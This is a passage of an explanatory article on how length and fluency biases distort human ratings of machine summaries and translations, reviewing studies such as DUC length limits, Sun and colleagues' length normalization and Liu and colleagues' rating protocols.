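# Length and fluency biases in human evaluation of summarization and machine translation

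## Length, fluency and adequacy in judging summaries and translations

Length bias and fluency bias are systematic errors in how people rate machine-written text. Raters with a length bias score a text higher because it is longer, and raters with a fluency bias score it higher than its content deserves because it reads well. Length bias appears most clearly in automatic summarization, and fluency bias in machine translation.

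Researchers use human ratings to rank summarization and translation systems and to check automatic metrics, programs that score text without a person. Developers also train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer, then train a policy, the model that generates the text, to score well on the reward model. Some evaluations now replace the human rater with a language model, called a model judge. A distortion in the original human ratings can carry over into the rankings, metrics, trained models and model judges.

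### Adequacy, fluency, faithfulness and coverage

Suppose two systems translate this sentence from a German newspaper into English: *Die Brücke bleibt bis Montag gesperrt, weil Prüfer zwei Risse gefunden haben* ("The bridge stays closed until Monday because inspectors have found two cracks").

- The smooth translation: "The bridge will close on Monday because inspectors have found two cracks."
- The clumsy translation: "The bridge stays until Monday closed, because inspectors two cracks found have."

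The smooth translation is grammatical, but it is wrong about when the bridge is closed, which is what a driver needs to know. Someone who reads it on Saturday will set off for a bridge that is already shut. The clumsy translation keeps the German word order and sounds absurd, but a driver who reads it will know to stay away until Monday.

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text reads, regardless of its source. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source. A translation can read smoothly but misstate the source, or convey it correctly in clumsy prose. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) stress in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that judging the two takes different evidence. A reader can judge fluency largely from the output, but judging adequacy requires comparing the output with the source, because a smooth translation may show no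 sign of its mistakes.

An adequate translation also keeps ambiguity in the source if the target language has a natural way to do so. Gain and his co-authors use the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's. A translation that picks one of them adds information that isn't in the source.

Adequacy and fluency differ often enough to matter when researchers rank real systems. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared translation systems in pairs, using errors that annotators had marked in their output. Adequacy and fluency did not favor the same system in 26 to 33 percent of the pairs, depending on the data set.

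Summaries need two further terms. Faithfulness is whether the document supports everything in the summary, and coverage is how much of the document's important information the summary contains. Suppose the German sentence opens a longer news report, which adds that buses will take the ring road and that a school across the river will open late. "The bridge is shut until Monday" is a faithful summary with low coverage. "The bridge is shut until Monday, buses will take the ring road, and repairs will cost two million euros" covers more but is unfaithful, because the report never mentions a cost. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a work on automatic evaluation, equates faithfulness with precision, which measures how much of a text's content belongs there. Coverage is then close to recall, which measures how much of the content that belongs in a text is included.

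*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual rule for faithfulness, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Each extra sentence therefore adds a risk of failure. If each sentence had an independent 5 percent chance of containing an unsupported claim, a three-sentence summary would be faithful about 86 percent of the time and a ten-sentence summary only about 60 percent of the time. A rater who instead asks whether the summary is mostly right will barely notice the difference, since on average 95 percent of the sentences are supported in both cases.

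Researchers do not use these names consistently. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, call adequacy "accuracy". Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, call faithfulness "consistency", and their "relevance" combines coverage with a penalty for padding. "Fluency" is probably the loosest term. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, cite three evaluations of it. One offered hardly any definition, another meant grammatical form, and another included correct logic. According to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), researchers almost never gave raters of translations a proper definition of fluency, so raters have mostly had to use their own. A rater who thinks an illogical sentence cannot be fluent is partly judging its meaning.

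### Why length misleads in summarization and fluency in translation

Translators have little control over length. Gale and Church (1993), in *A Program for Aligning Sentences in Bilingual Corpora*, measured paragraphs in the English and German versions of a Swiss bank's economic reports and found a correlation of 0.991 between their lengths in characters. The German was about 10 percent longer. Their program matched sentences with their translations almost entirely by length, with an error rate of 4 percent. The ratio varies by language pair. *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization* (2018) estimates that an English sentence is usually about 1.2 times as long as a Chinese one with the same meaning. Within a language pair, though, two competent translations of the same sentence will be similar in length, and a translation twice as long as expected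 probably has a visible flaw.

With length nearly fixed, translations differ mainly in how they read and in what they mean. Raters can tell at once how a sentence reads, but checking its meaning requires someone who knows both languages to go through it phrase by phrase. Popov and his co-authors note that annotators look for shortcuts and often prioritize surface properties over those that need deeper analysis. They also cite median times of 34 and 49 seconds per passage under two standard rating procedures. At that pace, a rater could easily miss the difference between "until Monday" and "on Monday".

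A summary has no single correct length. The same report could be summarized in one sentence or six, and both summaries could be good for some readers. Length fits well into what *HEDS 3.0* (2024), a questionnaire for documenting human evaluations, calls a "feature", a property of which more may be better or worse depending on the setting. Grammaticality, by contrast, is a matter of correctness, and a text without grammatical errors cannot score any higher. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) observe that some users want concise summaries and others want informative ones. They recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, as early summarization contests did by setting a maximum length.

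A longer summary has room for more facts, so length and coverage tend to rise together. Evaluators can see length at a glance, but to judge coverage they have to read the whole document and decide what in it was important. It is therefore tempting for them to judge coverage by length, and this habit is hard to catch because length is often a fairly good guide to coverage.

Fluency can mislead raters of summaries too, because an invented claim can be as well written as a true one. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from a project on summarizing clinical trials with language models, using a scale on which 3 meant fully faithful and 1 a clear violation. Unsupported claims had the lowest mean score of six categories, at 1.55. Only one person scored this small sample, but a score that low is serious in medicine.

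### Ways of asking for a judgment

People designing an evaluation have to decide how raters will answer and what they will see while doing so. Raters usually answer on a rating scale or by pairwise comparison.

On a rating scale, the rater gives each text a number, from 1 to 5 in Fabbri and colleagues' study and from 1 to 100 in Popov and colleagues'. Scales allow a separate score for each quality, so the smooth translation could receive a high score for fluency and a low one for adequacy. However, Fabbri and colleagues found that crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, gave similar scores on all four qualities they rated, possibly because their overall impression of the summary influenced each score. Raters may also disagree about what a 4 means.

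In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, and differences too small to show up on a five-point scale can still decide the choice. But if a rater picks the longer of two summaries, the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater preferred it for an extra fact or just for its length. Placing the texts side by side also makes a difference in length easy to notice.

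The problems a rater can detect depend more on the material shown than on the form of the answer. A rater who sees only the summary or translation can find bad grammar, repetition, muddled order and perhaps a claim that is implausible on its face. This rater cannot find the error in the smooth translation and would reasonably prefer it to the clumsy one. The rater also cannot judge coverage, because a summary does not show what its writer left out. Such ratings are still useful as a baseline for general taste, which is why Liu and colleagues collected them.

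Some evaluations give raters a reference, a human-written summary or translation that serves as the standard of comparison. If the reference for the bridge sentence reads "The bridge will stay closed until Monday", a rater with no German can see that the smooth translation has the day wrong, which is a large practical advantage. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes an early five-point adequacy scale on which raters judged how much of the reference's meaning reappeared in the translation. But a reference is only one acceptable version. If the reference for the Ravi sentence assigns the proposal to Mohan, a rater may mark down a translation that rightly leaves the question open. A reference can also contain a mistake, and a system that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

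For summaries the difficulty is greater, because two good summarizers may choose different facts. A reference that omits the bus diversion gives a rater no ground for rewarding a summary that includes it. Liu and colleagues make the comparison with a reference more exact by breaking the reference into single facts and asking raters whether each fact appears in the system's summary. The basic score is the fraction matched:

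score = (reference facts found in the summary) / (all facts in the reference)

A summary that contains three of four facts scores 0.75. Raters agree much more often on whether a summary contains a particular fact than on its overall quality. The score measures coverage only of the facts the reference writer chose. Adding text can never lower it, so a summary loses no points for padding or for the invented repair bill of two million euros.

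Raters can check adequacy, faithfulness and coverage directly only if they have the source. For translation this means hiring people who read both languages well, and for summarization it means paying people to read whole documents. Even then, the evaluator cannot be sure that raters used the source. Zhang and colleagues compared human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence checks by language models. On two of four collections, the human verdicts consistently fitted an average over the sentences better than a strict rule requiring every sentence to be supported. On the other two, the evidence was mixed. Manual review confirmed unsupported claims in some summaries that people had judged faithful.

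### Bias, confound and legitimate preference

None of this makes it wrong to prefer a longer summary. Take three summaries of the bridge report.

- The short summary: "The bridge is shut until Monday."
- The fuller summary: "The bridge is shut until Monday because of two cracks, and buses will take the ring road."
- The padded summary: "According to the report, the bridge, which crosses the river, is currently shut and will remain shut until Monday."

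A rater who scores the fuller summary above the short one may have a legitimate preference for coverage, since the fuller one includes the cause and the diversion, and many readers would want both. Scoring the padded summary above the short one is length bias, because the extra words add almost no information.

In practice, the summary a rater prefers often has both an additional fact and fifteen additional words, some of them useless. A length confound is a difference in length between two outputs that makes it unclear whether a higher rating reflects better writing or only more of it. Unlike a bias, which is a tendency of the rater, a confound is a property of the comparison, so it can occur even when the rater is perfectly fair. A correlation between length and ratings does not establish a bias, since fair raters who value coverage would also produce one.

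Researchers respond with length controls, which are steps in data collection, rating or analysis meant to remove the effect of length from a comparison. Fabbri and colleagues, for example, told raters to penalize redundancy and excess information. Researchers can also set a length in advance, called a length budget, and ask raters to judge how well a text uses the space. Liu and colleagues correct the scores afterwards. They multiply their fact-matching score by a penalty when a summary is longer than its reference, and they tune the penalty to remove the correlation between score and length.

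Controlling for length can overcorrect. If longer summaries really did contain more of what readers needed, forcing the correlation between length and ratings to zero takes away credit they deserved. How much of the correlation to remove depends on how the summaries will be used. A phone alert has no room to mention a bus diversion, but a briefing for a town's transport office would be poor without it.

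The same distinctions apply to fluency. Readers can reasonably want natural prose, and a publisher could reasonably reject the clumsy translation however accurate it is. This preference becomes a bias when raters asked to judge adequacy give marks for smoothness, or when an overall score favors the smooth translation because the rater never noticed the wrong day. Fluency can also be confounded with adequacy. A system that writes better English may also preserve the meaning of the German better, in which case fluency and adequacy scores would rise together even if every rater were careful. To distinguish this from bias, a researcher needs translations that are high in one quality and low in the other, or an independent check of the meaning by someone who has read the source.

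## Why longer summaries get higher ratings

### From fixed lengths to free ones

Summarization researchers once controlled for length when comparing systems. In the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), the US standards agency NIST gave every competing system the same news articles and the same maximum length. The contests ran from 2001 to 2007, according to NIST's *Document Understanding Conferences* website, and then became a track of the Text Analysis Conference.

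NIST's *DUC 2004* limited a summary of one article to 75 characters and a summary of about ten related articles to 665, counting spaces and punctuation. NIST cut off anything past the limit before scoring and gave no bonus for coming in under it. The organizers had in mind an application with a fixed amount of space, where text that doesn't fit is useless and unused space is wasted. A system therefore gained nothing by writing more than its rivals. NIST also truncated summaries in later years, at 250 words in *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* and at 100 words for one task in the 2007 document of the same name.

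*DUC in context* (Over, Dang and Harman, 2007) reports that NIST asked for summaries of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words in its 2001 and 2002 contests. Scores generally fell as the target length got shorter, but the systems' relative performance hardly changed. This suggests that almost any target length would have produced the same winner, as long as it was the same for every system.

Neural networks ended this practice. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, date the change to 2015, after which most new systems produced summaries of whatever length they had learned. They do not think this was necessarily bad, since earlier research had found that people want different lengths depending on what they are looking for. But it made length a confound in comparisons between systems.

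### A warning from sentence compression

Researchers who worked on sentence compression, the task of shortening a single sentence, had already run into this problem. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Evaluating sentence compression*, measured length by the compression rate:

compression rate = (words in the shortened sentence) / (words in the original) × 100

A higher compression rate means a longer output. In one example, annotators cut a 31-word sentence about the charges against the bomber Ted Kaczynski to 17 or 18 words in three acceptable ways, each keeping different details.

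Napoles and her co-authors had a leading system shorten 250 sentences to various percentages of their original length, and asked judges to score grammar and meaning from 1 to 5. Both scores fell steadily as the sentences got shorter. To check that the system itself wasn't the cause, they shortened another 50 sentences by hand. Scores for these fell most sharply below 40 percent of the original length. A person can often shorten a sentence to about that length without much harm, but cutting it further means removing something important.

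Napoles and her co-authors concluded that a difference of only 5 percentage points in compression rate could shift ratings by as much as 0.1 points, and that many published comparisons were therefore invalid. In one of these, a system by Clarke and Lapata scored higher than one by McDonald, 3.76 to 3.50 for meaning and 3.53 to 3.17 for grammar, but it kept 78 percent of the original words and McDonald's kept 69 percent. When they repeated the comparison with both systems at about 64 percent, McDonald's scored higher on both measures. Its lead was not statistically significant, so the new test doesn't show that McDonald's system was better, though it removes most of the reason for thinking it was worse.

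Napoles and colleagues proposed that researchers claim an improvement only when the new system scores higher at the same length, or at least as high with shorter output. Their rule doesn't determine which system is better when the longer output scores higher, as it usually does in summarization.

The judges need not have been biased, since every deleted word can remove meaning or break the grammar.

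### Sun and colleagues' pilot study

Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in whole summaries. They took 60 articles from Newsroom, a collection of news stories with summaries, and had crowd workers rate six systems' summaries of them from 1 to 7. They excluded a seventh system because its developers had not trained it properly.

Of the six systems, Lead-3 and Fragments matter most here. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. Fragments pieces together text from the article to show the best a system could do by copying. TextRank picks the most central sentences, up to 50 words. The other three are versions of the pointer-generator, a neural network that can copy words or produce its own. They differ in their training data.

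| System | Average words | Informativeness | Normalized informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 31 | 2.96 | 0.75 |
| Pointer-generator N | 42 | 3.10 | 0.73 |
| TextRank | 49 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| Pointer-generator S | 68 | 3.28 | 0.68 |
| Pointer-generator C | 71 | 3.22 | 0.66 |
| Lead-3 | 79 | 3.36 | 0.67 |

The informativeness column shows the average ratings for how well the summaries captured the article's key points. These ratings have a 0.96 correlation with length. Ranking the systems by word count gives the same order, except that one pair of neighbors is swapped. Still, the highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

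Six systems are very few for a correlation. The longer and shorter summaries also came from different programs, so some other difference between the programs may explain the correlation. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which only the length varied. They took the opening sentences of each article, up to a limit of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words. Because they kept sentences whole, the summaries averaged 38, 53, 75 and 93 words. Three workers rated each summary next to a reference, which they could assume contained all the key points.

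Informativeness rose from 4.13 for the shortest summaries to 4.55, 4.94 and 5.22, with smaller gains as the summaries got longer.

This is good evidence of a length confound, but not of length bias. Each longer summary began with the whole of the shorter one and then added to it, so even a fair rater would have to find it at least as informative. The study did not test padded summaries, which would have been needed to show bias.

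The choice of questions also favored longer summaries. The workers who compared the six systems rated how informative a summary was, whether it could replace the article, and how much more they could learn by reading the article. Long summaries have an advantage on all three. Another question was about whether the summary agreed with the article. Only two were about conciseness: how efficiently the summary conveyed the main point, which the researchers called verbosity, and how much unnecessary content it had.

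### Dividing by a baseline of the same length

To correct for length, Sun and colleagues compared each system with a simple baseline that writes the same amount. They first developed this method for ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The DUC-era standard was ROUGE recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. Adding text to a summary can raise its recall but never lower it. Researchers later switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, because they expected it to penalize long summaries.

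On a standard set of news articles, however, F1 rose steeply with length at first and declined only gradually beyond about 100 words. The 16 systems that Sun and colleagues re-examined averaged between 43 and 85 words, so most of them could still gain by writing more. Even sentences picked at random scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85. The researchers used these random summaries as the baseline:

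normalized score = (score of the system) / (score of a baseline with the same average length)

Compressing one system's sentences shortened its summaries from 82 words to 43 and lowered its score from 0.409 to 0.362. After normalization, the compressed version scored 1.47, compared with 1.38 for the full version, and was the third best of the 16.

Sun and colleagues had also considered a penalty for summaries longer or shorter than the reference. They decided against it because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. (The later penalty by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues makes a similar assumption, but only for summaries that are too long.)

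To adjust the human ratings for length, the researchers divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating a baseline of opening-sentence summaries would get at the same length. Lead-3 had the highest informativeness of the six systems, at 3.36. Its summaries were 79 words long, and the baseline would score about 5.00 at that length, so lead-3's normalized score is 0.67. Fragments had the lowest informativeness, at 2.96, but the baseline would score only about 3.95 at its length of 31 words, which gives a normalized score of 0.75. After normalization, Fragments ranks first and lead-3 second to last.

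One reason to doubt the new order is that Fragments' baseline value is extrapolated, because its summaries were shorter than any the researchers had tested as a baseline. This doesn't matter much, since Fragments would score 0.72 and stay ahead of lead-3 even with the shortest tested baseline's value of 4.13.

Lead-3 scores 0.67, although it consists of opening sentences, like the baseline, and so should score about 1. Its score is lower because the workers who rated the baseline gave much higher marks than those who rated Lead-3. Only the baseline's raters saw a reference, so the normalization divides ratings from one kind of task by ratings from another.

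The baseline also rose faster with length, by about 1.05 points between 31 and 79 words, while only 0.4 points separated Fragments from lead-3. The reference may have made missing facts easier to notice, or opening sentences in news may be so good that adding one helps more than adding a sentence from another system. In either case, the normalization overcorrects, replacing a strong advantage for long summaries with an equally strong advantage for short ones. The correlation between the normalized scores in the table and length is about −0.97.

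A normalized score measures how good a summary is for its length. Someone who wants to know what happened may still be better off with lead-3, even if its normalized score is lower.

Sun and colleagues overstate these results in their published abstract, where they write that "humans prefer short summaries in terms of the verbosity of a summary" but consider longer ones to be of higher quality overall. From shortest to longest, the opening-sentence summaries scored 4.58, 4.35, 4.42 and 4.32 for verbosity, on a scale where a higher score means a less wordy summary. The shortest scored best, but scores did not fall steadily as length increased, as the researchers acknowledge in the body of the paper.

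Among the six systems, longer summaries even tended to get better verbosity scores, with a correlation of 0.73, and Fragments got the worst score despite having the shortest summaries. That correlation is not statistically significant with so few systems. It may also reflect the wording of the question, since a choppy summary can convey its point inefficiently without being long. The workers never rated overall quality. The closest question was whether the summary could replace the article, and its correlation with length, 0.71, was not significant either.

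### Length in OpenAI's released comparisons

A much larger set of judgments became available when OpenAI released the human comparisons it had collected for its 2020 work on training summarizers. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) used these comparisons to try to work out what people had preferred. They gave each summary labels, such as "fluent", "no invented facts" or "in the shortest quarter". When raters preferred one summary to another, each label that only the preferred summary had counted as a win over each label that only the other had.

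The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each label i a strength p such that

probability that label i beats label j = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The analysis used 5,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, along with 2,058 Reddit pairs and 1,254 news pairs formed from summaries that raters had scored individually.

Shortness was among the ten least favored labels in all three sets, along with having many invented facts and straying from the main point. Raters of news summaries favored length more than anything else. The longest quarter by character count had a strength of 0.0875 and the shortest quarter 0.0053, or odds of more than 16 to 1 in favor of the longest. In the Reddit comparisons, the odds were only about 2.4 to 1, and the longest quarter did barely better than the second longest. Even there, being in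 the longest quarter (0.0335) was favored almost as strongly as containing no invented facts (0.0377).

These odds do not isolate the effect of length, because each win or loss counts toward every label a summary has. If short summaries lose because they leave out important facts, those losses still count against the label for shortness. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries did tend to cover very little of the source. Their analysis shows clearly that raters disliked very short summaries, but it can't show how raters would have judged two summaries with the same facts and different word counts.

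### Metrics and model judges that reward length

Automatic metrics can help make that distinction, because researchers can use them to score summaries unrelated to the article. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested 14 metrics on three data sets and compared only cases in which the articles and references had similar lengths. Most metrics scored longer summaries higher. The researchers then shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for an unrelated article. Longer summaries were no longer better matches, but several metrics still scored them higher. Moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised ROUGE's single-word score by 0.3 to 0.9 points out of 100, while BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, went down. Guo and Vosoughi also compared their own correction with Sun and colleagues' normalization, using human ratings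 of coherence as the standard. At its best setting, their correction lowered agreement with the human ratings for one metric, while Sun and colleagues' lowered it for five. Coherence is an odd standard here, since a summary can be coherent and still leave out important points. Metrics can also be biased against length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found that metrics that judge translations without a reference predict too many errors in longer texts.

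Scores from model judges can be mistaken for human preferences. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process. Factual consistency was best at 50 tokens, but the "LLM Overall" rating was highest at 150. The paper takes this as a sign that human evaluators like more comprehensive summaries, although the rating's name indicates that a language model gave it. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of model judges, returned to rules similar to DUC's. It used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and prompted models to write 100-word summaries.

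### When people prefer the shorter summary

In several recent studies, human raters did not prefer the longer summary. The largest, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared human-written summaries with those of five leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents ranging from Chinese fiction to European Union law. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources in every collection, but crowd workers ranked them above the models' summaries in 66 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model and collection. The workers also found the human summaries more informative.

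This does not fit well with a simple rule that more words bring higher ratings. But the researchers did not vary length alone, and the human writers also used a wider vocabulary and packed more into each sentence. Raters may still have had some bias toward length that these advantages outweighed. The raters do not seem to have noticed the models' extra length much. On a subset of 120 documents, they preferred the human summary for informativeness 71 percent of the time, but for conciseness only 49 percent.

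Whether longer summaries get higher ratings depends on what raters are asked to consider. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), from a Dutch hospital, compared AI summaries averaging 124 words with physicians' summaries averaging 204. The physicians' summaries had a higher median score for completeness, 5.0 against 4.5, and the AI summaries scored higher for conciseness by the same margin. The total score, which also included correctness, was 14 out of 15 for both. If the evaluators had rated only completeness, as most of the informativeness questions above in effect ask raters to do, the longer summaries would have scored higher.

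In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians judged summaries of simulated patient records. Only 40.5 percent agreed that the AI summaries had no superfluous information, compared with 91.9 percent for the clinician-written ones. But they thought the AI summaries left out fewer important details, and more of them would have accepted an AI summary than a clinician's for clinical use without edits. This looks like a reasonable preference rather than a bias, because a doctor can skip an unnecessary sentence but may not know that an allergy is missing.

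Longer summaries can also be harder to read. *NexusSum* (2025) describes a small comparison of summaries of three Korean television dramas, in which a simple prompt produced 219 words on average and a more elaborate method produced 609. It reports that readability rose by 1.5 points when a model rewrote the long summaries in the concise style of the short ones. The rewriting changed the style as well as the length, so the gain may not be due to length.

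Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked thirty participants to edit AI-written summaries to suit either children or busy managers, which let them change the length themselves. Their versions for children averaged 88 tokens, while those by GPT-4o, a language model told to act as a participant, averaged 157. The difference was much smaller for managers.

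People who can cut a summary may well want it shorter than their ratings suggest. But deleting a sentence is also the easiest edit. In one group, every participant seems to have done little else, which the researchers took as a possible sign of fatigue. They had also excluded 16 people who made no changes to the first summary, some of whom may have been happy with its length.

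## When ratings follow general taste instead of the source

A rater can form an opinion of a summary in seconds, before opening the source document, and may then report that first impression when asked to judge coverage. The score alone would not show that this had happened. If it happens often, paying raters to read the source wastes money, because they would give much the same scores without reading it.

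### One set of summaries, four protocols

Liu and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* by taking the source away. They used 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard news dataset, and summaries of those articles from 12 systems trained for the task. Crowd workers from a single pool judged the summaries under four protocols, with three workers per summary.

- **Summary alone:** Workers imagined that the text summarized a longer news article and rated how good a summary it seemed.
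- **Summary with source:** Workers rated how well the summary captured the article's key points, considering whether it contained all the important aspects and only those.
- **Summary with reference:** Workers rated how much of the same information the summary and the reference contained, whatever words they used.
- **Fact matching:** Workers marked which single facts from the reference appeared in the summary.

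The first three protocols used a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the articles and then correlated the 12 averages.

| Correlation with | Summary alone | Summary with source | Summary with reference | Fact matching, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with source | 0.926 | – | −0.247 | −0.093 |
| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 | −0.296 |

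Workers who had the article ranked the systems almost exactly as workers without it did, and both groups favored systems with longer output. Ratings from workers who had the article were not positively related to either reference-based measure, although those two measures correlated with each other at 0.762.

With only twelve systems, the correlation of −0.093 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. But the pattern also appears, more weakly, among individual summaries of the same article. Ratings made with the source correlated at 0.526 with ratings of the summary alone, at 0.545 with length and at 0.075 with fact matching.

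Workers also agreed least when they had the source article. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.35 with the summary alone, 0.27 with the reference and 0.22 with the source article. Agreement on fact matching, measured on a larger set, was 0.76. Perhaps some workers checked the article and others didn't, or they all checked it but disagreed about what was important.

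A small study of four raters, covering around 20 articles, supports the explanation based on taste. The scores a rater gave with the source article correlated at 0.404 with the same rater's scores without it, but only at 0.188 with the average score from other people who had seen the article. If the article had largely determined the scores, people who had read it should have agreed more closely. However, four raters are a very small sample, and even careful raters would show some of this gap because they bring their own ideas of a good summary to each task.

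### The length penalty

Liu and colleagues' penalty for long summaries adjusts the fact-matching score as follows:

adjusted score = (share of facts matched) × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α))

Here |s| and |r| are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and α sets how strict the penalty is. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is 0 and the score doesn't change. Beyond that length, the score falls as the summary gets longer.

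Suppose a 77-word summary contains 44 percent of the facts in a 55-word reference, and α is 2. The summary is 1.4 times as long as the reference, so the exponent is (1 − 1.4) / 2 = −0.2. Since exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, the adjusted score is 0.44 × 0.82, or about 0.36.

A smaller α makes the penalty harsher. Liu and colleagues tuned α to cancel the correlation with length and got 2 for CNN/Daily Mail, 5 for a collection of BBC articles and 0.5 for a collection of dialogues. The invented summary would score 0.41 with the BBC value and 0.20 with the dialogue value. These values come from the data, not from evidence about how much readers dislike extra words.

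The penalty changes the ranking considerably. GLOBAL, which had the shortest summaries at 55.5 words, matched the fewest facts of the 12 systems but ranked fifth after the penalty. GSum, which had the longest at 77.6 words, dropped from second to fourth.

The −0.093 is also less striking than it looks. In the averages Liu and colleagues published for the 12 systems, fact matching before the penalty correlates with length at about 0.76, and the longer summaries did contain more of the reference's facts. Ratings with the source also rise with length, so removing length from only one of the two measures makes them look less related. Liu and colleagues applied the penalty because their other protocols were meant to count unnecessary content as well as missing content.

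The ratings made with the reference are better evidence of a mismatch because they involve no formula. But they also put long summaries at a disadvantage. All 12 systems wrote summaries that were longer than the references, so a longer summary usually contained more that was missing from the reference.

### Equal length, unequal ratings

Length explains only part of the correlation between ratings made with the source and ratings made without it. Controlling for length lowers the correlation across the 12 systems from 0.926 to about 0.74, which is still high.

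Liu and colleagues also compared two of those systems, BART and BRIO, with two more general models. One was T0, trained on many tasks including summarization. The other was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained partly on outputs that people rated highly.

| | Average words | Summary alone | Summary with source | Summary with reference | Facts matched, before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
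| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3's and BART's summaries were the same length on average, but workers preferred GPT-3's even when they rated without the article, so something other than length must have appealed to them, most likely GPT-3's writing style. When workers had the article, GPT-3's lead over BART grew from 0.14 to 0.24 points. The increase could be chance, or some workers may have checked the summaries against the article and liked what they found.

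GPT-3 did worst on both measures based on the reference, but a summary of one football article shows why this result is hard to interpret. BRIO's summary matched 77 percent of the reference's facts and GPT-3's matched 33 percent, partly because GPT-3's left out that the injured player, Oscar, was Brazilian and went off at half-time. It included instead that television pundits thought the goalkeeper's collision with him deserved a penalty, and that some thought it deserved a red card. Workers who had the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. They may have been following their own taste, but many readers would consider the pundits' views on a red card more important than Oscar's nationality.

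### Good summaries and poor references

The 0.926 may arise without rater bias, since a system that picks the right facts may also write well and so score highly whether or not raters see the article.

The quality of the references might explain why ratings made with the source had so little to do with the reference. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found that crowd workers rated the references in two standard news collections below most systems' summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail references began as bullet points on a web page and also came last in Liu and colleagues' ratings. A rater who had read the article carefully would often have good reason to disagree with them. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues that treating references as the truth may be too restrictive when models write about as well as people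 do.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of reference quality, and their correlations alone cannot show that raters ignored the articles. The results for individual raters make it more likely that taste strongly influenced the ratings. A stronger test would alter facts in the summaries, or pair them with the wrong articles as Guo and Vosoughi did for automatic metrics, and check whether the ratings fell.

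Depending on the rating protocol, a developer could judge the same automatic metric excellent or useless. Across the 12 systems, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.840 with the ratings with the reference, but −0.212 with the ratings with the source.

### Preferences for model-written news

Some researchers have wanted to measure taste. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, had raters choose the best and worst of three summaries of recent news articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC. The researchers did not define quality and told raters to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3 wrote the best summary for 58 percent of the CNN articles and 57 percent of the BBC ones. The next most preferred models were BRIO for CNN, at 36 percent, and T0 for the BBC, at 30 percent.

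GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, so Goyal and her co-authors checked whether GPT-3's lead in votes over its nearest rival grew with its lead in length. The correlation was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. They had the impression that GPT-3's summaries were easier to read, and wordier without containing more information. Length did matter when raters chose the worst summary. For CNN, they often said they chose T0 because its summaries were short.

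Gross errors, at least, can outweigh a pleasant style. These raters were instructed to check facts and mark down summaries that got them wrong, and they often gave misleading or incorrect information as their reason for ranking BRIO last on the BBC articles.

The raters also disagreed a lot. The three raters assigned to an article all chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30 percent of the articles, and at least one of them chose its nearest rival for more than 60 percent.

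Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues studied such disagreements using summaries of nearly equal length, citing Liu and colleagues' finding that length was a confound. They hired freelance writers to summarize news articles in about 50 words and had a GPT-3 model do the same. The model kept exceeding the limit, so they asked it for 25 words and got about 50. Six raters then compared 100 pairs of summaries, in which the human summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

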